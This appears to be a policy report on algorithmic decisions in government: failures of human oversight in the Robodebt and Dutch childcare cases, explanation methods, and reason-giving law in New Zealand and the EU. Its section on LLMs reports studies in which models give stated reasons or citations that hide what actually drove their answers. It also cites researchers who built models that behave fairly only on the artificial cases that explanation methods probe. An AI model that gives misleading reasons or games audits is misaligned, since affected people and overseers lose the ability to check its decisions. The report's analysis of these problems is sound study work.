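Green mainly objects to how governments use the promise of human review. He examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by software, 14 emphasise human discretion and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Stats NZ's 2018 report is among those that stress the need to keep people involved. According to Green, most of the evidence suggests that people can't reliably provide the protection expected of them.

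He argues that promising human oversight also does harm, because an agency can answer doubts about a flawed system by pointing to the official who makes the final decision, and so faces less pressure to fix the system or abandon it. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. When critics pointed out its limitations, the service described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion".

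Oversight can also shift the blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false match by facial recognition software. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers for how they used it, and the police chief blamed sloppy investigation. The department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Yet the chief himself had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, and the department's leaders had chosen to use it.

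Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask those staff to judge its predictions. Green thinks judging a prediction is harder than making one unaided, and the results from Vaccaro and colleagues support him for tasks that the software does better than people.

He wants agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, explaining why the decision suits one and giving evidence that the proposed oversight works. Developers would test the arrangement with ordinary volunteers, then with the officials who will use it, and the public or an elected body would have to approve the result. Software could make decisions that need little discretion, under light supervision, if the algorithm is trustworthy. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is poor, people should decide alone.

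Walter (2023), in a policy brief for the German economic research institute ZEW, similarly concludes that nobody should rely on human oversight if tests show that it fails to prevent harm or makes the harm worse.

### What people still add

The best reply to Green is that staff catch errors when they know something the model does not. He acknowledges the Allegheny evaluation, which is stronger evidence than most laboratory studies because it covers real decisions by experienced staff. Cheng and colleagues (2022) examined four years of decisions in the same county. Following the algorithm alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children referred for investigation. Staff reduced the gap to 9 points. This shows that they were not simply approving the algorithm's scores, though it does not prove that their decisions were more accurate.

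Unusual cases are another reason to keep people involved. A model learns from past cases, so it is likely to do worst on applicants whose circumstances rarely appear in them. HIIG argues, based on its study of lending, that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Loan officers and benefits caseworkers face the same difficulty when an applicant has an irregular income or documents in another country. Average accuracy is a poor measure of such a reviewer's value, because the reviewer may be needed in only one case in 200.

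Human reviewers can also be held responsible for decisions. *Better together*, an article on human oversight in the EU's AI Act, treats accountability and empathy as parts of fairness. On that view, an applicant should be able to deal with someone who can understand her situation and must answer for the decision, even if that person is no more accurate than the software.

This argument works only if officials have power over what they are held responsible for. In Poland, a clerk could reasonably answer for what she wrote down in an interview, but not for the number of points each answer earned. *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, 2025) traces discrepancies between the law and the algorithm to decisions made behind the scenes during its development. The people who made those decisions are responsible for them. So Green's criticism applies to agencies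 that use front-line staff to excuse a bad system, but much less to agencies that give staff useful information and regularly test what they catch.

### Robodebt: removing the check to save money

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when an agency drops human checks. From 2015 to 2019, the government used data matching and a simple averaging rule, not AI, to recover supposed overpayments of benefits.

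Officials had long compared the income people reported to Centrelink, the benefits agency, with the annual income on record at the tax office. A mismatch didn't prove an overpayment, because benefits depended on what someone earned each fortnight. Staff therefore examined selected cases and, if necessary, asked employers for pay records. This took so much work that the agency could pursue only a small share of the mismatches.

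Robodebt removed most of that work. The agency wrote to people asking them to explain the difference. If someone did not reply, or could not find payslips that were sometimes years old, the software spread their annual income evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Suppose a woman earns $2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year, she correctly reports no income and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under the rules of this invented scheme, the benefit stops if income reaches $1,000 a fortnight. The software averages her annual income of $26,000 over all 26 fortnights and gets exactly $1,000, so it classes her as ineligible for the whole year and issues a bill for $6,500 that she does not owe.

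Lawyers in the social services department warned in 2014 that the law did not allow debts calculated this way. The government did not concede this in court until 2019. In 2021, a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

People noticed the problem while the scheme was running. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned her superiors that it was producing false debts, but she had no authority to stop it. From 2017, members of an appeals tribunal rejected individual debts based on averaging. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so each ruling helped only the person who had challenged the debt, and the software kept using the same rule.

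If agency staff had recalculated a few hundred randomly chosen automated debts from pay records, they would have found false debts within weeks, at little cost. Relying on individuals to object was a poor substitute, because many had no payslips and some assumed the government must be right.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair: scores without reasons

From 2013, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being wrong or fraudulent. One factor in the score was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Staff reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the software gave them almost no information about what to check.

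Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the officials who reviewed high-scoring applications received no information about why the scores were high. An official could not tell whether a score was due to a discrepancy in the hours of childcare or to the parent's nationality, so she could neither confirm nor dismiss the suspicion. The safest course was to search the whole file for faults, and a thorough search of a long file will often find something, such as a missing signature.

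Small faults had severe consequences because the tax administration read the law very strictly. A parent who could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs could lose the benefit for the whole year. If she had received €10,000 and was €200 short on her own contribution, she might have to repay all €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019.

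The selection could also have reinforced itself. If staff checked some families' files more closely, they would find more faults there, and a model that learned from those results would send staff more applications from similar families. Officials who saw only the scores could not have recognised the pattern, because each case looked like a separate decision.

The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that the tax administration's use of nationality had been unlawful and discriminatory. By the time the government resigned over the affair in January 2021, tens of thousands of parents had suffered, many with debts they could not pay. The model was only one cause, since fraud teams had also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to their customers without needing a score for each family. If the model had given a reason with each score, staff could have cleared some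 innocent parents much sooner, but a parent who was €200 short would still have faced a demand for the full amount.

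## Why it is hard to explain how a result was reached

Dutch officials needed a reason with each risk score, and reasons are much easier to get from some kinds of model than from others. If an agency's software sends a parent's application for a childcare payment to staff for extra checks, the way the software works determines how much the parent and the official can find out about that result.

### One flagged application, five kinds of model

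With a written rule, the software might flag any claim for at least 10 per cent more hours than the childcare provider reported. In this invented case, the parent claimed 120 hours and the provider reported 100, so the rule and those two numbers fully explain the flag. The parent can check both numbers, and the official can ask whoever wrote the rule why the limit is 10 per cent.

Logistic regression, one of the simplest trained models, adds up weighted facts and turns the total into a probability:

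probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

Suppose the total starts at −3. A mismatch in hours adds 1.5, a new provider adds 0.8, and each change of personal details in the past year adds 0.4. The parent has a mismatch, a new provider and two changes, so her total is 0.1 and her probability of an error is 52 per cent. The software flags anything above 50 per cent. Without the mismatch, the probability would have been 20 per cent, so the official can see how much that fact counted. He can't see why a new provider adds 0.8, because the weight only reflects a pattern in past claims.

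A random forest might run a parent's application through 500 decision trees, each a series of up to ten yes-or-no questions, and flag it because 290 of the trees classify it as needing a check. Staff can print every tree, but a full account of the result could run to 5,000 questions and answers. A new provider may count against the parent in some trees and in her favour in others, depending on her other answers, so no single weight describes its effect.

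A neural text classifier could process the note she wrote about her change of hours. It converts the words into lists of numbers and combines them in several layers, using perhaps millions of weights that an official cannot interpret. Staff can delete a word and run the model again. If deleting "cousin" cuts the score from 0.58 to 0.35, they know the word mattered but not why. The model may have picked up a real problem with payments to relatives, or a way of writing that is common in families whose claims used to be checked more often.

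Finally, the agency could use an LLM with retrieved documents. The software searches the benefit's guidance and the parent's file for relevant passages and adds them to the LLM's instructions. The LLM then returns a recommendation with reasons and citations. These reasons are text that the model generated along with the result, not a record of the calculation, although they look like the best explanation of the five. The prototype of ClassifAI, the ONS coding tool, returned a similar "Reasoning" field with each code. Data Science Campus included the field because it might help with data collection, but had not evaluated the quality of the reasoning.

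### Shapley values

For forests and neural networks, agencies often rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the result. Many of these methods give each input a share of the credit for the result. A prominent one uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a joint payoff among players. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes how this method treats a model's inputs as the players and the model's output as the payoff.

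Suppose a model's output is 0.30 with neither of two facts about an applicant, 0.50 with fact A alone, 0.40 with fact B alone and 0.90 with both. Together the facts raise the output by 0.60, although separately they raise it by only 0.20 and 0.10. To divide the 0.60 between them, the method includes the facts in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the output.

| Order | A adds | B adds |
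|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| B, then A | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Average (the Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The two values sum to 0.60, so they account for the whole difference. This is the only way to divide the total that meets three conditions: inputs that always contribute the same amount get equal credit, an input that never contributes gets none, and if two payoffs are added together, so are their credits.

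The result is easy to misread. Without A, the applicant's score would have been 0.40, because half of the 0.60 arises only when both facts are present. An applicant who learns that A contributed 0.35 may think it would have been 0.55. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of variables. New Zealand's reconviction model has around 30, which can form more than a billion combinations, so the software would normally estimate the values for a model of that size.

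Most models need a value for every input, so the method also needs a definition of "without A". It can replace A with values drawn from other people, whatever their other characteristics. This can create impossible cases, such as a 20-year-old with convictions going back 25 years. The training data included no such person, so the model's output for him is close to arbitrary, but it still affects the explanation. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated in real cases but behaved differently in the artificial ones, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

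Alternatively, the method can draw values only from people who resemble the applicant in other respects. It then has to estimate how all the inputs relate to each other, and it may attribute part of the result to an input the model doesn't use, because that input is correlated with one it does. This would help an auditor looking for a hidden stand-in for ethnicity, but a parent who wants to know what to correct in her file could waste time on an entry the model never used.

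Duplicated information also changes the values. Suppose the agency links a second database that contains an exact copy of B. The model's outputs stay the same, but under the formula that Kumar and colleagues derive for this case, A's value rises from 0.35 to 0.40 and B's falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The copy also gets 0.10, so B and its copy together count for less than B did alone. If B were a sensitive characteristic, it would look much less important in an audit that included the copy than in one that left it out.

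*Feature Importance* (2023) compares the Shapley value with LOCO, which measures how much accuracy a model loses when an input is removed. LOCO would give both B and its copy a value of zero, since the model can do without either. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exact Shapley values can give no credit to an input that matters for a prediction and some credit to one that is irrelevant. The proof does not show that such cases are common in models agencies use, but an agency that sends people these values as reasons would have no easy way to tell which are misleading.

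### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant may care less about how much each factor contributed to a decision than about what would have changed it. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed giving people the second kind of explanation. In their example, a bank tells someone that it refused him a loan because he earned £30,000, and that it would have approved the loan if he had earned £45,000.

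Suppose software refuses a woman a housing payment because it has her weekly income as $820. The agency could write that she would have received the payment if her income had been $780. If she actually earned $760, she knows which record to dispute. She doesn't need to understand the model, and the agency can produce the explanation for any kind of model by changing the inputs and running it again. Wachter and colleagues wanted people to get such explanations for both favourable and unfavourable decisions, even when software only contributed to them.

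However, a single refusal usually has many valid counterfactuals. The woman might also have received the payment if her rent had been $30 higher, if she had had another child, or if she had been over 65. All of these can be true at once, so somebody has to choose which to put in the letter. The smallest change is not always the most useful one, because she may be unable to make it, or it may leave her worse off. For example, she could cut her hours to get below $780 and lose more in wages than she gains from the payment. An agency could also choose a true counterfactual that draws attention away from an input it would find hard to defend.

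Wachter and colleagues suggest giving several counterfactuals, which helps with most of these problems. But each one still assumes everything else stays the same. If the woman worked less, her childcare costs might fall too, and that could change her entitlement again.

Counterfactuals also describe how the decision-maker decides, not how the world works. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person because he is a Capricorn. "If he had been born in another month, I would not have trusted him" accurately explains the decision, even though the reason is terrible. Such an explanation may be just what someone needs to challenge a decision.

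### When explanation methods disagree

An agency that uses two methods to explain the same result may get two different reasons. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods to explain the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Many used SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, and LIME, which makes small changes to a case and fits a simple linear model to the results.

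The data scientists did not expect the numbers to match, because the methods use different scales. They considered the methods to disagree if they gave different inputs as the most important, ranked them differently or gave them opposite effects. One data scientist had seen a loan refusal where bankruptcy counted towards the refusal under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues compared six explanation methods on four real datasets and found that they often disagreed. They also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86 per cent of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to resolve the disagreement. A caseworker is in a worse position, because she probably sees only one explanation and does not know that another method might have given a different one.

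*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree more often. This would spare agencies some choices between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree on the same wrong explanation. A better check is to change the supposedly decisive input, run the model again and see whether the result changes.

### Rudin's case for interpretable models

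Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she argues that decisions with serious consequences should be made with interpretable models, which are simple or constrained enough for people to follow, instead of black boxes that need explaining.

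She points out that a separate explanation of a black-box model can't be completely accurate, because if it were, it could replace the model. An explanation that matches the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are.

An explanation can match a model's results and still be wrong about how the model works. COMPAS is a commercial tool that many American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica approximated its scores with a simple model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not depend on race except through its correlations with age and criminal history. That would not make its scores fair, but someone trying to fix them would need to know which explanation was right. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the tool's workings are secret.

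Rudin calls it a myth that an agency must give up accuracy to use a model it can understand, at least for data in columns with clear meanings. A model with three if-then rules, based only on age and past crimes, predicted rearrest as well as COMPAS, which requires more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. The simpler model also leaves less room for clerical mistakes. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error.

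Rudin also worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid. The performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1 per cent on the same data. Understanding the models helped the team find faults in the data, and correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

Rudin later proposed that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision unless they can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) predicts that this rule would exclude nearly all black boxes from such decisions. But proving that no comparable interpretable model exists may be impossible. It would be more practical to require an agency to build a good interpretable model, test it against the black box and publish both results.

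Rudin's argument is less convincing when software has to read text or images. A single pixel means nothing by itself, unlike a person's age or number of convictions, and the facial recognition used in passport renewals would be hard to write as three rules. Rudin accepts that deep learning has major advantages for images, although she believes developers can make such models partly interpretable without losing accuracy.

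The evidence is mixed on whether language models code text better than simpler, interpretable models. In the first test of ClassifAI, the LLM agreed with clerks only slightly more often than logistic regression did, so ONS would have lost little by using the simpler model. The US Census Bureau's language model, however, nearly doubled the share of records coded without a clerk. A better interpretable model might also have beaten the bureau's old software, but the gap between that software and the language model is large.

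An agency can sometimes combine an LLM with a written rule. The LLM could extract the rent, the dates and the number of children from an applicant's letter, and the agency could apply the rule once the applicant had confirmed these details. Nobody could explain how the LLM extracted them, but the applicant could see whether they were correct. This would not work when interpreting the document requires the judgement itself, such as deciding from a doctor's report whether someone is fit to work.

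### What an LLM cites and what it uses

An agency that uses an LLM can show officials which documents the software retrieved, and can ask the model to explain its output. Neither reveals what caused the output, so the agency has to run experiments to find out.

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between correct and faithful citations. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also influenced the statement. For example, an LLM has learned from its training data that Berlin is the capital of Germany, so it can give that answer without using any retrieved document and then cite one that happens to mention it. In the paper's experiment, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful in this way.

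Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a small open model. The model answered a question using five passages and cited one for each sentence. They then copied four words from its answer into a passage it had not cited, and asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

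On three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9 to 15 per cent of citations moved to the altered passage, compared with 3 per cent on a fourth set based on web pages. These figures are not comparable with the earlier study's 57 per cent, because that study used a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared. They may also understate how many citations are unfaithful, since a citation that did not move could still be unfaithful.

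For many decisions, a correct citation is enough to justify the result. If the guidance an LLM cites does require a refusal, an official can read it and adopt it as her own reason, however the model came to cite it. But she can't tell from the citation whether something improper, such as the applicant's name, also affected the recommendation.

### Asking an LLM for its reasons

An LLM's stated reasons can leave out a fact that strongly affects its answers. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5, an older model, to choose between two candidates for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 per cent of 100 trials. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else the same, it chose the older candidate, now a woman, 70 per cent of the time. The explanations cited age, skills and character but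 never gender, so someone reading one of them would have had no sign that anything was wrong.

Matton and colleagues turned this into a general method. A second LLM changes one fact in a question, and the researchers measure how much the model's answers shift. They then check whether the model's explanations most often mention the facts that shift its answers most. They found misleading explanations on medical questions too, including from the more capable GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

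Newer models often write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether this text is more reliable by adding hints to multiple-choice questions for 12 open models. Some hints presented an answer as someone's opinion. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of cases for the worst model and 89.9 per cent for the best.

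A search for key phrases found acknowledgements of hints in about 87.5 per cent of the intermediate reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers, so an agency that keeps only the final answer would lose most of the evidence. In ordinary casework, an official who types "this looks like a refusal to me" before asking for a recommendation has given the model a hint, and the recommendation may repeat her opinion without mentioning it.

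The percentage of a model's reasoning judged faithful depends heavily on who or what judges it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases. Under these methods, 69.7, 74.4 and 82.6 per cent of the reasoning counted as faithful. One model ranked first under the most lenient method and seventh under the strictest, which required the hint to be an actual reason for the answer, not merely mentioned in the text. Different faithfulness scores advertised by vendors are therefore a poor basis for an agency to choose between two products.

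Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether explanations help people predict what a model will do next. In practice, other LLMs made the predictions. They saw a model's answer to one case, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and predicted its answer to a similar case that differed in one or two details. They did this with and without the model's explanation. The researchers measured the benefit as a share of the possible improvement:

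gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, it removes nine of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, the gain was between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations were more useful than those other models wrote for the same answers, even when the other models were stronger. So the stated reasons contain information about how a model behaves.

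But in 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it made the car swerve. An official who had read the first explanation would reasonably have expected it to let the car continue again.

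Mayne and colleagues found little sign that models were generally concealing social bias. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common when the second person's level of education differed, but no more common when their sex or race differed. The researchers think the models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant facts.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Young tested whether models disclose an improper influence, while Mayne and colleagues mostly tested ordinary differences between cases. An official can use an LLM's reasons as a rough guide to how it treats typical applications, but shouldn't rely on them to reveal that something irrelevant affected the result.

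### Finding out what caused the output

If an applicant complains about a refusal that an LLM recommended, the agency cannot reliably find out why by giving the model her case again and asking for its reasons. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) explains that the same model can give different answers and reasons each time it processes the same case, and that asking for an explanation can itself make its predictions worse. The new explanation is therefore not evidence of how the model reached its original recommendation.

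A better test is to run the case many times, then change one fact and run it many times again. A single pair of answers about the nurses would have shown almost nothing. The agency needs to use the same model version, instructions and retrieved documents throughout. The test shows which facts affect the result, but not how the model processes them. It would be expensive to test every case this way, but not to test complaints and a random sample.

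Developers may be able to improve the explanations. *Position* (2026) suggests using tests of this kind in training, so that models learn to give reasons consistent with their behaviour. Khan and Bhuyan's results suggest that explanations won't become more faithful automatically. They tested three models that developers had trained further by rewarding correct answers, and the models' citations were no more faithful than the original model's.

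### Obstacles outside the model

Even a simple model can be hard to explain if its data comes from several agencies. New Zealand's model for school leavers, for example, uses reports to the child protection agency as well as school records. If a young woman asks why she got a high rating, a full answer could reveal that somebody once reported her parents. Wachter and colleagues list other people's privacy among the reasons organisations give for withholding details. The ministry that calculates the rating may also not know whether a school recorded her absences correctly.

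Agencies may also define the same thing differently. P. K. Mishra, Principal Secretary to India's prime minister, wants the central and state governments to use common definitions and classifications, according to The Tribune's *Data quality and harmonisation key to policy, AI-driven growth*. If "household" means everyone at an address in one database and a single family in another, an applicant may not recognise the household described in the explanation she gets.

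Vendors can have a financial reason to keep their models secret. Rudin notes that a company that charges for each prediction could lose its profits if a simple public model worked equally well. So a trade secret may protect the vendor's price rather than any advantage in accuracy. An agency's power to insist on disclosure is greatest before it signs the contract.

Agencies also worry, sometimes with good reason, that people will use explanations to cheat. If a benefits office announced that it never checked claims below $500, people would soon submit many false claims just under that amount. The risk depends on how easily people can change the information used in the decision. They can easily change how much they claim or how they word an answer, but not their age, and income that an employer reports to the tax office is hard to falsify. An agency can explain the influence of age and reported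 income without helping anyone to cheat, and can show the rest to an auditor or a tribunal in confidence.

When an official combines a score with her own judgement, an explanation of the model covers only part of the decision. COMPAS does not take into account how serious the current offence is, so judges have to do that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know this. A judge who assumes that the score already reflects the seriousness of the offence might give it too little weight. The official's own account of the decision may also be unreliable, because she may not realise how much the score influenced her.

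A case from a tax agency shows how people's questions can go beyond the model. *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support* (2018) quotes an analyst there who said staff sometimes justified a result by listing the inputs and the output, and were unhappy doing so. The agency then introduced a model that flagged certain tax deductions for refusal. The law did not allow these deductions, but the agency had often accepted them by mistake in earlier years. So many people called to complain that the agency had to build a tool to give call-centre staff an explanation for each client. Many callers probably wanted to know why the result differed from last year's, which the new model alone could not explain.

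### Whether explanations help citizens and reviewers

*A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made people more likely to see a decision as fair, whether a person or a machine had made it. The reasons also significantly reduced the difference in perceived fairness between human and machine decisions.

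Reassuring people is a good reason to give explanations, but a plausible false explanation might reassure them just as well as a true one, and someone who accepts it is less likely to appeal. An agency should therefore also measure whether explanations help people notice wrong decisions. It could compare how many errors applicants successfully challenge with and without an explanation.

Krishna and colleagues cite experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes. This is a problem for Rudin's proposal, because people who can follow a model are not necessarily better at checking it. They may do worse because a readable formula makes a result look more trustworthy, or gives them so many details that they miss an unusual fact in the case.

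Explanations made no significant difference in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. An LLM's written analysis of a case helped people only when a separate algorithm selected which parts to show. A short explanation that points to something the official can check, such as a mismatch between two records, is probably more useful than a complete one.

Explanations may be most valuable to the people who build and maintain the software. *Interpretable Machine Learning* cites a survey which found that organisations often used explanations internally to find faults rather than showing them to users. A developer can test a suspicious explanation on thousands of cases, while an applicant can only check it against her own case.

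### Explaining a modelled statistic

Statistics offices face a different version of the problem, because a published figure may affect millions of people without being a decision about any of them. Bhardwaj, in *AI models can 'lend false confidence' to blind spots in data*, reports a speech Mishra gave on India's Statistics Day, 29 June 2026. For a figure that a model imputes (fills in where data is missing) or nowcasts (estimates for the present before full data arrives), Mishra asked whether the statistical system could "audit it, explain it, and own it as it owns a survey result".

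Auditing is the easiest of these. An office can hide some answers it already has, use the model to fill them in and compare the results with the real answers. It can also check each nowcast against the final figure a few months later.

Users of a modelled figure mainly need to know what data went into it, how much of it the model supplied and how large the error could be. The office doesn't need to give a reason for every record. But if a nowcast of economic growth suddenly falls, users will also want to know why. Shapley values can divide the fall among the incoming figures, such as retail sales, electricity use and freight. Because these figures tend to move together, the division will be partly arbitrary, so the office should be careful about naming a single cause.

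Results are harder to explain when they rely on data that another body controls. Mishra said that the credibility of India's statistics had rested for 75 years partly on the statistics ministry's control of its surveys, since it wrote the questions and drew the sample. The ministry does not control the records that other ministries create. If one of them changes who can claim a benefit, the number of claimants may fall even though nobody's circumstances have changed, and a model that uses the records could wrongly show a fall in need.

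Mishra did not see these questions as reasons to hold back, but he warned that a model reproduces the gaps in its data. Suppose an office trains a model on tax records to estimate missing incomes. People who work informally and pay no tax are absent from those records, so the model's estimates will reflect only taxpayers. The office could fill every blank in the table and explain every step of the calculation, but its figures for informal workers could still be badly wrong.

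## What the law requires agencies to explain and leave to people

The law may require an agency that uses software in its decisions to give the people affected its reasons, and to have a person make or review the decision. New Zealand, the European Union and the United Kingdom differ on when each requirement applies.

Suppose a woman applies for a housing payment. A trained model estimates a 70 per cent chance that she is not entitled to it, and the agency refuses her application. The software might send the refusal automatically, or an official might look at the score, spend a minute on the file and sign the letter. The law can treat these two refusals very differently.

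### Reasons in New Zealand

Under section 23 of New Zealand's *Official Information Act 1982*, the woman can ask for a written statement of the agency's findings on the important facts, the information behind those findings and the reasons for the decision. If none exists, the agency has to write one, normally within 20 working days, according to *Requests for reasons for a decision or recommendation* (2019) by the Office of the Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about public agencies.

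The statement must give the real reasons, including every step from the facts to the decision, and the agency can't improve them with hindsight. An official who adopted someone else's recommendation can't just refer to the report it came from. A letter telling the woman that a model scored her application at 70 per cent would be inadequate, because the score is only a conclusion.

Two of the Ombudsman's cases show how much detail the law requires. A health board told an unsuccessful applicant for a nursing job that another candidate had ranked higher on the required competencies. The Ombudsman made the board say which competencies it meant and how it had ranked the candidates. In the other case, the Ministry of Health told a specialist assessor that it had not reappointed him because some of his reports showed a poor understanding of the role. The Ombudsman did not make the ministry identify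 the reports. By analogy, the agency would probably have to tell the woman which facts counted against her and why, but would not have to give her the full calculation.

In February 2026 the Office of the Ombudsman applied these rules to AI in a letter to Johniel Bocacao, a master's student at Victoria University of Wellington. *The OIA and algorithm-based decision-making* (2026) is general advice, not a ruling, and tells agencies to record the real reasoning for each decision at the time, whether a person or an AI made it. If an AI helped an official decide, the agency may have to explain what the AI did and how it influenced the result. An agency that can't explain a decision afterwards risks criticism from the Ombudsman, who may not accept that the decision was sound.

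The office did not advise that opaque models are unlawful. Bocacao, in *AI systems and OIA section 22 and 23*, had proposed a stricter reading, under which an agency must show the computations that led to the result and cannot rely on an approximate explanation produced afterwards. The office's reply neither accepted nor rejected that reading.

His reading is persuasive where two explanation methods give different reasons for the same refusal, because an agency can hardly present either as its actual reason without further evidence. A printout of thousands of calculations wouldn't be enough either, since the office expects a statement that doesn't leave the woman guessing. The safest course is to use a model that staff can trace, or to have an official establish the facts and make the decision herself. If the official confirms that the woman's income is above the limit and refuses for that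 reason, the agency can honestly give that reason, as long as it also discloses the model's role.

Section 22 of the same Act gives people access to documents containing the rules an agency uses to decide cases like theirs. Computer files count as documents, and the office advises agencies to keep a clear record of the parameters or instructions they give an AI. The written instructions for an LLM that recommends refusals would almost certainly qualify. Bocacao argued that a model's weights also qualify, but a list of a million numbers would not help the woman much even if he is right. If an agency has good reason to withhold part of a document, it must normally release the rest or a summary.

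Only citizens, permanent residents, people in New Zealand and companies with a base there can use these rights, so someone refused a visa while abroad usually can't. The rights also cover only decisions, which the 2019 guide defines as conclusions reached after consideration, excluding matters that nobody actively considered. Read literally, that definition could allow an agency to deny that an automatic suspension of a benefit was a decision. The 2026 letter makes that argument hard to sustain, because it treats automated decisions as decisions that need reasons. A risk rating that only sends a file for extra checks could still fall outside the right, since the guide excludes steps on the way to a decision.

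### Explanations in the EU

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it supplied even suggested that her credit was good.

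An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose the woman's data, the formula, the value it gave her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

The CJEU instead required the firm to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be a concise, intelligible explanation. The judges added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed.

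For the housing payment, the agency might explain that the model used the applicant's income, rent and address history, and that it would have approved her if her income had been $40 a week lower. She could check the income figure against her payslips. The agency can't use the model's complexity as a reason to refuse an explanation. As in New Zealand, the explanation has to describe what actually happened, so a plausible account from an LLM or a post-hoc method is not enough unless the agency has confirmed by testing that it matches the model's behaviour.

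The firm also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the judgment, a firm that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the secret against the person's right to an explanation. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret. In New Zealand, the agency initially decides whether to withhold a trade secret, subject to a public interest test, and the person can complain to the Ombudsman. In both systems, an agency that buys a model needs a contract that lets it obtain and disclose enough to explain a result.

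This GDPR right covers only decisions that the law treats as automated. If an official really decided the housing application, the woman would have to rely on another source of law, such as her country's rules on administrative decisions. New Zealand's right does not require the decision to be automated.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills this gap. It covers decisions based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, even if a person made the final decision. According to *EU AI Act*, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

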